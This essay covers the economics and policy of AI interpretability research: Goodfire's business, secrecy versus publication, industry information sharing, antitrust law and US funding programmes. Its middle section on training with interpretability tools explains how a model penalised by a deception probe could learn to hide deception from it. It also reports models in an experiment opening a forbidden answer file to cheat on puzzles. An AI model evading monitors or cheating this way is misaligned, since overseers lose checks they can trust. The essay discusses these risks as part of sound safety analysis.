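Some observers couldn't see where the profits would come from. In a discussion in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, one critic assumed that Goodfire would have to help the leading AI companies train their models, because that is where the money is. McGrath replied that these companies would be "terrible customers". There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. At that price, a buyer would have good reason to do the work itself. Goodfire would also face the difficulty that Arrow saw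 in selling information, because it could hardly install its methods in the buyer's training system without revealing how they worked.

Nanda would instead look for customers among the many companies that adapt open-weight models, since these companies have less in-house expertise. He also thought that some investors might be making a speculative bet on an exciting field, since the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge had impressed many of them.

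Goodfire doesn't rely on keeping all of its science secret. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), reports that the company publishes its research freely and rents its tools to other AI companies. Ho explains that "the more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform".

This strategy can pay for quite basic science. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, published an essay arguing that networks look opaque largely because researchers have used bad tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example of a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. It seemed to mix unrelated concepts until he noticed that it responds to pointy things. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. He now estimates, from a random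 sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that this gives a complete picture, because a neuron might do something different in combination with others. Either way, a private company paid for the kind of research that Nelson expected companies to neglect, and then made the result freely available.

### Dependence on one seller

If one company owns the best tools for examining AI models, everyone who cares about safety may come to depend on it. Ember gave Goodfire some of this power. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* (2024) explains that the company removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour before the launch. Safety researchers who wanted to study those features had to ask Goodfire, which decided who got access. Goodfire had a good reason to remove them, since a customer could have used them to make a model more malicious, but they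 were also some of the features that a safety researcher would most want to see.

A seller may also discourage its staff from speaking up. The critic in the LessWrong discussion said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some of these were secret. McGrath replied that the company's default paperwork no longer included them. He declined to go into detail and accepted that this gave the critic a reason not to trust Goodfire.

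Defenders of commercial advantage can answer that publication and competition limit a seller's power. A researcher who didn't like Goodfire's rules could use Neuronpedia, or train a sparse autoencoder on Llama from published instructions. This answer works for open-weight models but not for Claude, because no competitor can offer a tool that reads Claude's activations unless Anthropic allows it. That problem comes from Anthropic's control of the model, so it would remain even if Anthropic published all its methods.

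### When a product disappears

Ember's customers had built on a service that Goodfire could switch off. Goodfire also controlled Paint With Ember, which it launched in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025). Users painted concepts, such as a pyramid or a lion's face, onto a canvas, and an image model drew them in those places. The conference page lists that application as retired too. A company can easily replace a drawing tool, but losing a safety monitor could leave a chatbot unprotected until the company's engineers build another.

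Users lost less than they might have because Goodfire had given away some of its work. In January 2025, it released the sparse autoencoders behind Ember with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and it later released the one behind Paint With Ember. Anyone who downloaded them can still use them. But Goodfire's example notebooks for the Llama autoencoders relied on Ember's API, so users now have to run the model themselves and write replacement code. That is manageable for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the 70-billion-parameter model needs expensive hardware.

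It isn't clear how many customers had to do this. Goodfire still offers monitoring on its newer platform and may have moved some of them there. Customers can protect themselves with a contract that gives them the code and weights if a service closes. Academics using a public API rarely have such a contract, though they most need to rerun old experiments.

### Training a model with the tools that check it

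Goodfire's most controversial plan is to use interpretability while a model is learning. McGrath calls this intentional design, and his essay illustrates it with a text that solves a maths problem in pirate slang. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts using the slang, and Goodfire wants it to learn only the maths.

To do this, its researchers have to see what a text would teach the model before the model learns it. They start from the gradient, which shows how a small change in each activation would affect the training error. They then calculate how much of it lies along each feature found by a sparse autoencoder. For feature i, with direction dᵢ and strength aᵢ(t) at word t, the score is

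sᵢ = average over t of aᵢ(t) · ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩,

where g(t) is the gradient at that word and the angle brackets measure how closely the two directions line up, scaled by their size. Features with large scores are the ones that the text would affect most. Some will have labels to do with maths and others with pirates. Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn it. McGrath writes that better algorithms exist, and that a language model could eventually choose which lessons to keep by following written principles.

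Critics fear that using interpretability tools in training will ruin them as a safety check. Suppose a probe detects deception, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the probe doesn't recognise. The probe stops firing in both cases, so a company that relies on it to test the finished model can't tell which has happened. Some safety researchers call training of this kind "the most forbidden technique".

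In his essay, Amodei hopes that interpretability will work like a medical scan, checking a model after training for a tendency to lie or seek power. That use would be lost if the model learned to pass the scan.

In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, Satya Benson warns that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. He accepts that choosing between parts of a gradient differs from penalising a detected thought, but doesn't know whether the difference is enough to prevent this. McGrath wants to replace the slow cycle of training a model, testing it and trying again. In the LessWrong discussion, the critic of Goodfire's business defended that cycle as one of the best assurances that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good.

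McGrath concedes that simple versions of the idea fail in this way. For its work on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training wrote an answer, the copy read it, and the probe examined the copy's activations. Training could not change the copy, so the model gained nothing by rearranging its own activations. According to McGrath, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

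He also suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a company can examine a model slowly and thoroughly before release. He admits this is still hypothetical. Many interpretability tools make the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he would endorse such training for a leading model only after someone had found a strong solution to this problem. But he would not promise to turn away leading AI companies, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or, later, a training method that had passed its tests. The critic thought one of those companies might buy Goodfire.

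Nanda defends the research but doesn't claim that companies should use it yet. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid measures taken from inside the model. These internal measures might capture things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it was being watched. He worries more about researchers retraining a probe while they train the model, since this could make the model harder to read in general. A frozen probe might fail, but a new one trained afterwards could still work. He also thinks it is too early to rely on interpretability as a final test, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models.

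Some commenters agreed that experiments should answer these questions, but they expected companies to get the burden of proof backwards. They thought a company under competitive pressure would probably use a technique that seems to stop cheating if nobody had shown that it hides anything. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily run the missing tests. They would need to know that the technique exists, which is an argument for publishing it.

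Goodfire supplied some of the evidence in November 2026. In an experiment Booth describes, researchers gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, the models learned to look almost every time. When the researchers used a probe to penalise cheating, the models almost never looked. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the one trained with it less than 1%.

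Researchers don't need the probe to check whether a model opened a file, so these models probably did stop cheating in this way. A lie about what a model intends is much harder to confirm. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the paper, said that training can shift the internal pattern but that recalibrating the probe could make it detectable again. He also said that stronger statistical tools found some patterns that simple probes missed. Fel's comments support Nanda's guess about retraining a probe afterwards. However, Goodfire had tested only models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and McGrath himself still listed the loss of monitorability among the hurdles.

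Secrecy would make the problem worse. McGrath's plan to test a model with tools that weren't used to train it works only if the testers know which tools were. An outside tester who unknowingly chose a probe that the company had used in training might approve a model that had learned to evade that probe. Amodei has proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models, but testers would also need to know how companies had used it in training.

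## The case for sharing only with trusted parties

Some researchers would withhold certain interpretability results even if nobody could profit from them. They fear that understanding how models work will help people build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. When research meant to understand or secure AI systems also makes them more capable, the gain is called a capability spillover. Supporters of restricted sharing would give the riskiest results only to people they trust not to exploit them.

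### How interpretability could make models more capable

Researchers who debated publication in April 2023 described three ways interpretability research could help make AI more capable. It might directly show how to improve a model, for example if someone redesigns a network to make it easier to read and finds that it also performs better. They knew of no such case. A finding might also motivate someone else to try a new design, as an Anthropic finding had already done for at least two papers. Finally, interpretability tools could let developers iterate faster. They often improve a model by changing its training and seeing what happens, so a tool that shows whether the model has learned a particular concept would help them avoid some failed attempts.

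What a company needs to withhold depends on how it fears rivals would use its research. Hearing about a finding may be enough to inspire a new design, so a company worried about this would have to keep the finding itself secret. A rival needs a working tool to iterate faster, so a company worried only about this could describe the finding and hold back the code.

The same researchers thought that the more useful a tool is for safety, the more useful it probably is for capabilities. A tool that could reliably explain why a model deceives people could probably also explain why it fails at maths. If so, there may have been few spillovers by 2023 only because the tools were still poor. Others pointed out that most progress in AI had come from trial and error and owed little to detailed understanding of networks. But trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which gives developers a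 reason to look for ideas elsewhere.

### Choosing an audience

One proposal is to choose the audience for each result separately. A researcher could send a private draft to a small circle, post on a specialist forum, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference. Each option reaches more people than the one before, and a larger share of them mainly want to make models more capable. This order doesn't always hold, since a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more readers than a conference paper.

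They considered new theories of how networks work the riskiest to publish, because these could change how developers design or train models. Probes seemed safer, and further examples of something already known seemed safer still. They advised researchers who were unsure to start with a small audience and ask someone more experienced, because publication can't be undone. They also warned that five harmless minor papers don't show that a major one would be harmless, because a few results probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm.

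A simple calculation shows when a small audience is better. Suppose that publishing a result would be worth B to safety but would do harm C by advancing capabilities, with both measured in the same units. A trusted circle could obtain a fraction f of the benefit, and there is a probability p that a member uses the result to advance capabilities anyway and causes the full harm. Publishing yields B − C and the circle yields fB − pC, so publishing is better when

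(1 − f)B > (1 − p)C.

If the circle can do half of the useful safety work and has a 1 in 4 chance of breaking its promise, publishing is better when B is more than 1.5 times C. If the circle can do 80% of the work, B has to be more than 3.75 times C. The people who debated publication thought most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community, which suggests that f, the share of the work the circle can do, is high. The outside tests of the NLA suggest that f is lower, since it is hard to know in advance who will find a method's faults.

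The calculation also weakens the argument that better tools call for more secrecy because they are more useful for both good and harm. If better tools make B and C both ten times larger, the best choice stays the same, although a mistake has larger consequences. The argument favours more secrecy only if C grows faster than B, or if people care more about avoiding the harm than about getting the benefit.

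Publishing a test for dangerous behaviour carries the same risk as using a probe in training, because developers who know the test may train a model to pass it, even unintentionally. Testers could keep some tests unpublished, even if companies had to disclose which interpretability tools they used in training.

### Soares's network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, encourages researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He would support a more permanent arrangement, a network of people from different organisations who share their results freely with each other and promise not to use them to make AI more powerful.

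Soares, who supports interpretability research, guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hurt its growth. But he expected a successful field to reach such insights before it had learned enough to make AI safe, and thought it would have to start working in private before then. He also considered it much more important to stop people from publishing research openly meant to increase capabilities.

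A network of trusted parties would have to decide whether to admit the leading AI companies. They have the most capable models and could use a safety result immediately, but they are also best placed to improve their products with it. A researcher who learns something from the network can't forget it when her employer asks her to improve the next model. If the network excludes the companies, though, its results may never reach the systems that people worry about.

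Some people in the 2023 debate had trouble imagining how private sharing would work. One supporter of secrecy, when asked, said he mostly meant keeping results within a single research group, because he had no better idea. Others suggested confidentiality agreements, lists of approved people and organisations, and a forum off the public internet. Caution could also backfire, because if the researchers who worry most about spillovers stop publishing, those who worry least will have more influence on the field.

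### Replies from other researchers

Neel Nanda thought the debate focused too much on publication and cared more about which research people choose to do. He wrote that most research that would be directly harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. He wanted a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and accepted that some of its work would do harm. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps someone build more capable models without improving anyone's understanding of them. He thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse researchers, especially newcomers, whose first projects are very unlikely to produce a real advance.

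Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. If someone had to do it, he wanted that person not to profit from the result. He also doubted that methods more useful for safety are usually more useful for capabilities too, because many methods that make a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task. He thought it could be especially important to publish those methods, since they pose little risk of advancing capabilities.

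The weakness of this advice is that researchers can't always tell in advance which projects are risky. Nelson's story about Pasteur's chickens is an example of this kind of surprise. A team could choose a harmless-looking question and still get a result that it shouldn't publish.

Lucius Bushnaq wanted interpretability researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, or at least to make promises of secrecy normal, rather than do so in a hurry later. He thought safety might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected that anyone who understood models that well could probably also make them far more capable, because he saw little sign that current designs are close to the best possible.

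A participant identified only as Richard would publish almost all interpretability work. He thought many other things were more worrying than the risk of publishing, and that people who objected were probably following a moral rule more than weighing the consequences. His view is compatible with Bushnaq's in the short term, because researchers can publish nearly everything while they prepare for the exceptions.

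None of the five appears to have publicly changed his mind. Nanda's more recent defence of research on using model internals in training is close to what he wrote in 2023. He expected then that such methods would improve both capabilities and safety, and he wanted researchers to find out whether they would ruin interpretability tools. The field has changed more than their views have. Goodfire began trying to train models with interpretability tools after Soares made his guess about distant capability gains.

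### What the leading companies share privately

The closest thing to Soares's network among large AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members can share information in three categories:

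- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Like Soares's promise, the agreement restricts what recipients may do with the information. Permitted uses include improving safeguards, designing safety tests and doing safety research. However, none of the three categories of information that companies can share covers research methods. If a company used interpretability to find a way around a rival's safeguards, it could share that finding as a weakness, but a general method such as the NLA doesn't clearly fit any category.

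The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The update doesn't mention interpretability, and there is no public evidence that companies have exchanged interpretability results through the Forum. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full information-sharing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check whether they have. The commenter also couldn't find out how the Forum would enforce the agreement.

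The same comment suggests that companies might still like such a channel because it carries less risk of bad publicity. A company's lawyers and press office may let researchers send a sensitive result to other developers but not to the public. The Forum also plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to try exchanging information with non-member companies. Those plans could eventually cover interpretability tools, but independent researchers such as Dingeto might not get to test them.

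### Competition law

Antitrust law limits agreements between rivals because companies could use them to raise prices or divide up a market. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that American AI companies share less about security than they should because their lawyers can't tell what is legal. In late 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

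The article's main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. The head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect foreign companies doing this, and had not discussed how to stop them. The people who wrote the article helped develop the legal change it recommends, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious.

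Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle for interpretability. Anthropic gave its rivals the NLA method by publishing it, and sending them the same paper privately seems no worse if nobody discussed prices or product plans. Private sharing does create two antitrust risks, however. A closed group of leading companies could put smaller competitors at a disadvantage by withholding useful research that publication would have given them. And if rivals promised each other not to use a discovery to improve their models, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to slow innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, raises that concern about agreements to slow AI development. Soares's promise is therefore legally riskier between companies than between individual researchers.

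Several officials doubt that companies need special permission to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head offered to meet any leading developer that had a concern. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could discuss safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect large companies from new competitors.

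OpenAI didn't think it needed a waiver either. Its policy chief said it had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Asianet's article doesn't mention interpretability.

Reassurance from officials has limits, because private companies and states can also sue. In 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still passed a law in 2015 to protect companies that shared it. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines for collaboration, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear protection for work on AI safety.

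In July 2026, Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the US Senate. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about certain serious risks without violating antitrust law. One of these risks is that an AI system could make it much harder for people to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deceiving them. Research on detecting deception inside a model would fit well in this category.

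A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve other purposes. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit other uses. A company may struggle to prove that it shared an interpretability tool only for safety if the tools that are most useful for safety also do the most to improve the product. Sharing a probe that detects a single kind of deception would be easier to defend than sharing a general method for explaining models.

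The bill would also cover agreements to delay or limit AI development, if the companies notify the Justice Department first. That might protect a promise between rivals not to use a discovery. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

It isn't clear whether this exemption will become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the Senate had not begun debating its version of that bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The 2015 cybersecurity law that served as a model will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

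### How to check a company's reasons for secrecy

A company that finds a way to make its model much easier to control might keep the method secret because it fears that reckless developers would use it to build something dangerous, or because it wants to sell a better product than its rivals. Outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied. If safety and capability benefits rise together, the results with the best safety reason for secrecy are also worth the most money.

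Asking a company why it is withholding a discovery doesn't help outsiders much in judging its motives. A detailed explanation could reveal the discovery, and a vague one could apply to almost anything. Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem with selling information, which buyers can't value until they know it. The company's staff may also be unsure of their own motives, especially if they hold shares in it.

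Someone outside the company would therefore have to see the result in confidence. Amodei has proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed the idea. Those evaluators could also review decisions not to publish.

For each result it withholds on safety grounds, a company could write down what harm it expects from publication and when it will reconsider. Evaluators would then check whether its behaviour fits the reason it gave. A company that fears advancing capabilities should not use the result to make its next model more capable. If it fears helping attackers, it can reasonably use the result to strengthen its safeguards. It should also be willing to show the result to a government institute, or to a competitor's safety team that accepts limits on its use, unless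 it can explain why it doesn't trust them.

Evaluators should also ask whether the company could publish part of the result, such as a warning about a fault without the tool that found it. They could announce how many of the company's reasons for withholding results they had accepted and rejected, without describing the results. They would only have to decide whether the danger alone justified withholding a result, not what the company's true motive was, since a result may be both dangerous and profitable.

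The review would work only if evaluators could see results that the company had not volunteered, and if the company could not dismiss evaluators for disagreeing. Casper's condition that people who do risky research should not profit from the result makes sense for evaluators too. Even then, a company could avoid the review by admitting that it was keeping a result for commercial reasons.

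## The case for paying for the work outside companies

Evaluators can question a company's reasons for secrecy, but they can't make it do research it doesn't want to do. Supporters of outside funding want governments or charities to fund that research, as Arrow recommended for research whose results ought to be free. University groups and non-profits would do the work. Most of them have no model to sell, so they lose no business by publishing.

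### What the money has to buy

Suppose a government gives a university the $5 million that the project in the three-developer example costs. If the university publishes the result, society gains as much as it would if one developer paid for the work and published it, but no developer takes a loss. If the university finishes in time, the grant also removes the reason for the secret race, because a developer gains no lead by spending $5 million on a result that its rivals can read for free.

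Paying for research outside companies works only if everyone can use the results, and a grant alone doesn't guarantee that. Since 1980, US law has let universities patent inventions they made with federal money. A university could sell one company an exclusive licence, and taxpayers would then have paid for that company's advantage. A funder that wants a public good has to require publication and a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. It should probably ask for trained tools as well, since Dingeto and Denamganaï were able to test the NLA without paying to train one.

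Somebody also has to maintain what the grant produced. Research code stops working when the software it relies on changes, and a hosted service needs chips and staff every day. A university's service could disappear at the end of a grant as suddenly as Ember did. A free licence helps because other people can take over the code, but they still need money to run it.

### A plan for the US government

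*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (2025) is a detailed proposal for public funding, written by a policy fellow for the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation. The memo's case is based more on the government's own needs than on market failure. Military and intelligence agencies want to use AI in situations where mistakes could be disastrous. In 2021, a national commission warned that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them.

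The memo gives examples of how interpretability might help. A model used by diplomats may rely on facts from before an alliance broke up or a government fell. Developers can edit a single fact in a model, but the edit often makes the model worse at other things, as do attempts to make it forget a secret it memorised from its training data. If developers knew how the model stores this information, they might be able to change or remove it with fewer side effects. A better understanding of how models process harmful requests could also help developers block jailbreaks, which they now find mostly by trial and error.

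The first of the memo's three recommendations is that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) would write their budget requests accordingly, and Congress would decide how much to give them. The agencies could start to offer money to researchers only after that.

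The memo also proposes research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability specialists. The agencies know about national security threats, the companies have the models, and the specialists have the tools. Together they would attack an AI system to find its weaknesses and then use interpretability to repair them. Such an agreement could give specialists access to closed models, which a grant alone cannot do. But an agency would be very unlikely to publish the weaknesses of a system that the military uses, so many of the findings would stay with the parties. The public would benefit from the general methods only if the agreement allowed the specialists to publish them.

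The third recommendation is that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. This gives companies a reason to do the research without direct government funding, but agencies have to know which systems are interpretable.

### Grants, prizes and other ways to pay

The memo lists several ways to fund interpretability research. They differ in who takes the risk of failure and in what the public gets if the research succeeds.

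| How the government pays | When it pays | Who loses if the research fails | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The government | Whatever the grant requires the researchers to publish |
| Prize | After someone reaches a stated goal | The entrants | The winning method, if the rules require publication |
| Research tax credit | After a company spends money on research | The company and the government | No right to the result, unless the law adds one |
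| Tax credit for users | After a business adopts an interpretable system | The developer | Wider use of such systems |
| Advance market commitment | After a company delivers a product that meets a specification | The company | A product to buy |
| First-buyer scheme | When an early version is for sale | The company, and the government if the product disappoints | A product to buy |

Grants suit basic research best, because nobody can specify a surprising discovery in advance. They also suit universities, which usually can't pay staff for years in the hope of a reward.

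The government pays nothing for a prize if everyone fails, but the entrants lose what they spent, so the prize has to be large enough to cover that risk. A team that must spend $5 million and has a 1 in 4 chance of winning needs a prize of $20 million to break even on average. Prizes are therefore more attractive to companies and well-funded groups than to a student with an unusual idea. A prize also needs a goal that judges can tell has been met. Finding a motive that the organisers trained into a model would work as a goal, because the organisers know the answer. Explaining how a model reasons would not, because the judges would have no known answer to check the explanation against.

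A tax credit has a different weakness, because it rewards secret research as much as published research. In the three-developer example, suppose the government refunds a fraction t of the $5 million that a developer spends on research. If its rivals are idle, the developer earns 3 + 5t million dollars by keeping the result secret and −1 + 5t million by publishing it, so secrecy stays $4 million ahead whatever the size of the credit. All three developers were going to do the research in secret anyway, so a 20% credit would cost the government $3 million and cover each developer's $1 million loss without producing any new knowledge.

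The government could instead give the credit only to developers that publish. A developer would then earn −1 + 5t by publishing and 3 by keeping the work secret, so it would choose to publish only if the credit exceeded 80% of the cost. For that much money, the government could almost pay a university to do the whole project. A smaller credit would be enough if the developer already had another reason to publish, such as attracting researchers, or if it suspected that its rivals had made the same discovery.

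In an advance market commitment, a government or charity promises to buy a product at a set price if a company develops it. Donors promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines. In a first-buyer scheme, which is simpler, an agency becomes the first customer for a new product so that the company can afford to improve it. Either could have helped Goodfire keep Ember going. But a company can sell a tool without revealing how it works, so these schemes mainly subsidise firms. An agency could get more for its money by requiring the company to release the code if it withdraws the product.

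Tax credits for businesses that use interpretable AI would increase demand for it, which might lead developers to do more research, but they would not give anyone outside the developer a right to see that research.

### Buying systems that nobody can rank

Several of these schemes depend on a measurement that doesn't exist. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that its plan for government purchasing needs a ranking of interpretability efforts, which is currently difficult to create. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, could develop standard measures, though even starting that work might be premature.

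The NLA is an example of this difficulty. Dingeto's test showed that false details hardly lower its score, so if an agency bought the system with the highest score, companies would work on raising the score, and the descriptions might not become more truthful.

The memo suggests that agencies account for opacity when they calculate a system's cost. Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or an interpretable one for $12 million, and the opaque system might have a hidden fault that would cost $60 million. At a 5% chance of a fault, the expected loss is $3 million and the interpretable system is cheaper overall, but at 2% the expected loss is only $1.2 million and the opaque system is cheaper. The interpretable system is the cheaper choice only if the chance is above 1 in 30, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. The calculation also assumes that inspecting the interpretable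 system would find the fault.

Agencies could begin by asking an easier yes-or-no question, whether the supplier will let the government's experts examine the model's activations. The answer is yes for any open-weight model. Access wouldn't show that anyone understands the model, but it would let the experts try to understand it.

### A proposal from people who would benefit

In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI policy, Bau, McGrath and two colleagues (2025) made their own proposal in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They compared interpretability to biochemistry. Successful drug companies don't guess at new medicines, because they understand the chemistry of the body. The researchers expected the AI industry to develop in the same way, and thought American companies were making a mistake by keeping their models closed.

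Their best evidence was about models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had released such models first, and the four considered them better than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But researchers who wanted to know how these models reason were studying R1, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its models.

Bau and colleagues wanted sustained federal funding for interpretability, including for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study large models remotely. They also proposed a NIST working group that would set technical standards for giving outsiders secure access to a model's computations. They asked the NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build computing facilities dedicated to interpretability, with priority for research on the most advanced models.

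This plan handles maintenance better than the Federation's. A prize or a one-year grant can pay for building a tool, but a shared service needs steady funding to keep running. Dedicated computing power would also help people most of the other schemes miss, such as students who can't afford to train an NLA.

All four led organisations or groups that could gain from the plan. David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, which the submission names as a recipient. Tom McGrath's company, Goodfire, could apply for the plan's grants for private companies. Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI models for companies and governments. Guaranteed access would make those audits easier. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could apply for the grants and the computing time.

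They listed these positions in the submission, and most people who know enough to write such a proposal work somewhere that would benefit from it. Their interests matter less for claims anyone can check, such as whether OpenAI gave researchers access to its models' internals. It is harder to judge whether the service Bau runs should be the model for a national standard, so an agency would do well to ask for competing designs.

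### What the US government did

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose goals included investing in interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping AI systems within limits that people set, and robustness means that they keep working when attacked. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the plan recommended a technology development programme for all three and called for prioritising fundamental advances in them. Breaking Defense reports that it also recommended hackathons, in which agencies would invite outside experts to test AI systems.

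The plan partly matches what the Federation of American Scientists' memo and Bau's group asked for, but it's hard to say whether either influenced it. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan left a NIST working group out of its interpretability recommendations, and the Federation later repeated its proposals on government purchasing and research agreements.

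The development programme became AI Forge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs with the NSF and a centre for AI standards at NIST. Its reasoning is close to Nelson's. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for applicants, argues that some national security problems get too little money because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, told the NSF that this research is difficult for companies or universities to do alone because it needs both the companies' scale and the universities' depth.

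Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the research questions at a workshop in January 2026. In June, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. *AI Forge Program* (2026), a copy of that request, describes projects that last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. It received nearly 130 responses, according to the programme's web page, *AI Forge*.

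GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, published the rules for applicants in *About AI Forge*. They capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million, which covers salaries and overheads but not computing. Each university could submit one proposal, on one question. Teams would also get cloud access to leading models and computing power.

DARPA seems to have become stricter about openness over the summer. In June it wanted members of the programme to share results with each other, "preferably" under an open-source licence. That would have allowed the participating companies, universities and agencies to keep the results among themselves, as a club good. The later rules tell teams to use permissive open-source licences and recommend Apache 2.0, which Anthropic chose for the NLA code. Teams must also disclose any earlier work their project relies on that others can't freely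 use. This is sensible, because free code is of little use if it needs a proprietary component.

Maintenance gets less attention. A project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the programme's governing council, so a team whose tool proves useful will have to find other funding for a second year.

The programme has been slow to reach researchers. Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, lists 24 August 2026 as the first deadline, 13 months after the Action Plan. On 25 November, GovSignals' home page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, presented a second set of research questions but listed no awards.

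### How much of the money is for interpretability

AI Forge covers more than interpretability, although that is one of its main subjects. It began with three research areas and now has four. DARPA also uses the word "interpretability" broadly, and a team could answer at least two of the five original interpretability questions without looking inside a model. One was how to explain failures that emerge after a long series of interactions, "without access to model internals". Another was how to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts.

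The other three questions fit better. They concern methods that show which internal mechanisms cause a decision, automatically generated explanations, and ways to follow the plans and memory of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. DARPA warns that automatic explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful narratives", a fault that outside researchers later measured in the NLA's descriptions. The new list has only two interpretability questions, about predicting failures and establishing their causes. The question about scientific work has moved to the new area.

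If DARPA made six awards a year at the first round's limit of $1.5 million and divided them equally among the three original areas, interpretability would get $3 million a year, not counting computing. Goodfire raised 50 times as much in February 2026 alone. Investors expect that money to last for years and to pay for sales as well as research, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But it also leaves out what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own teams.

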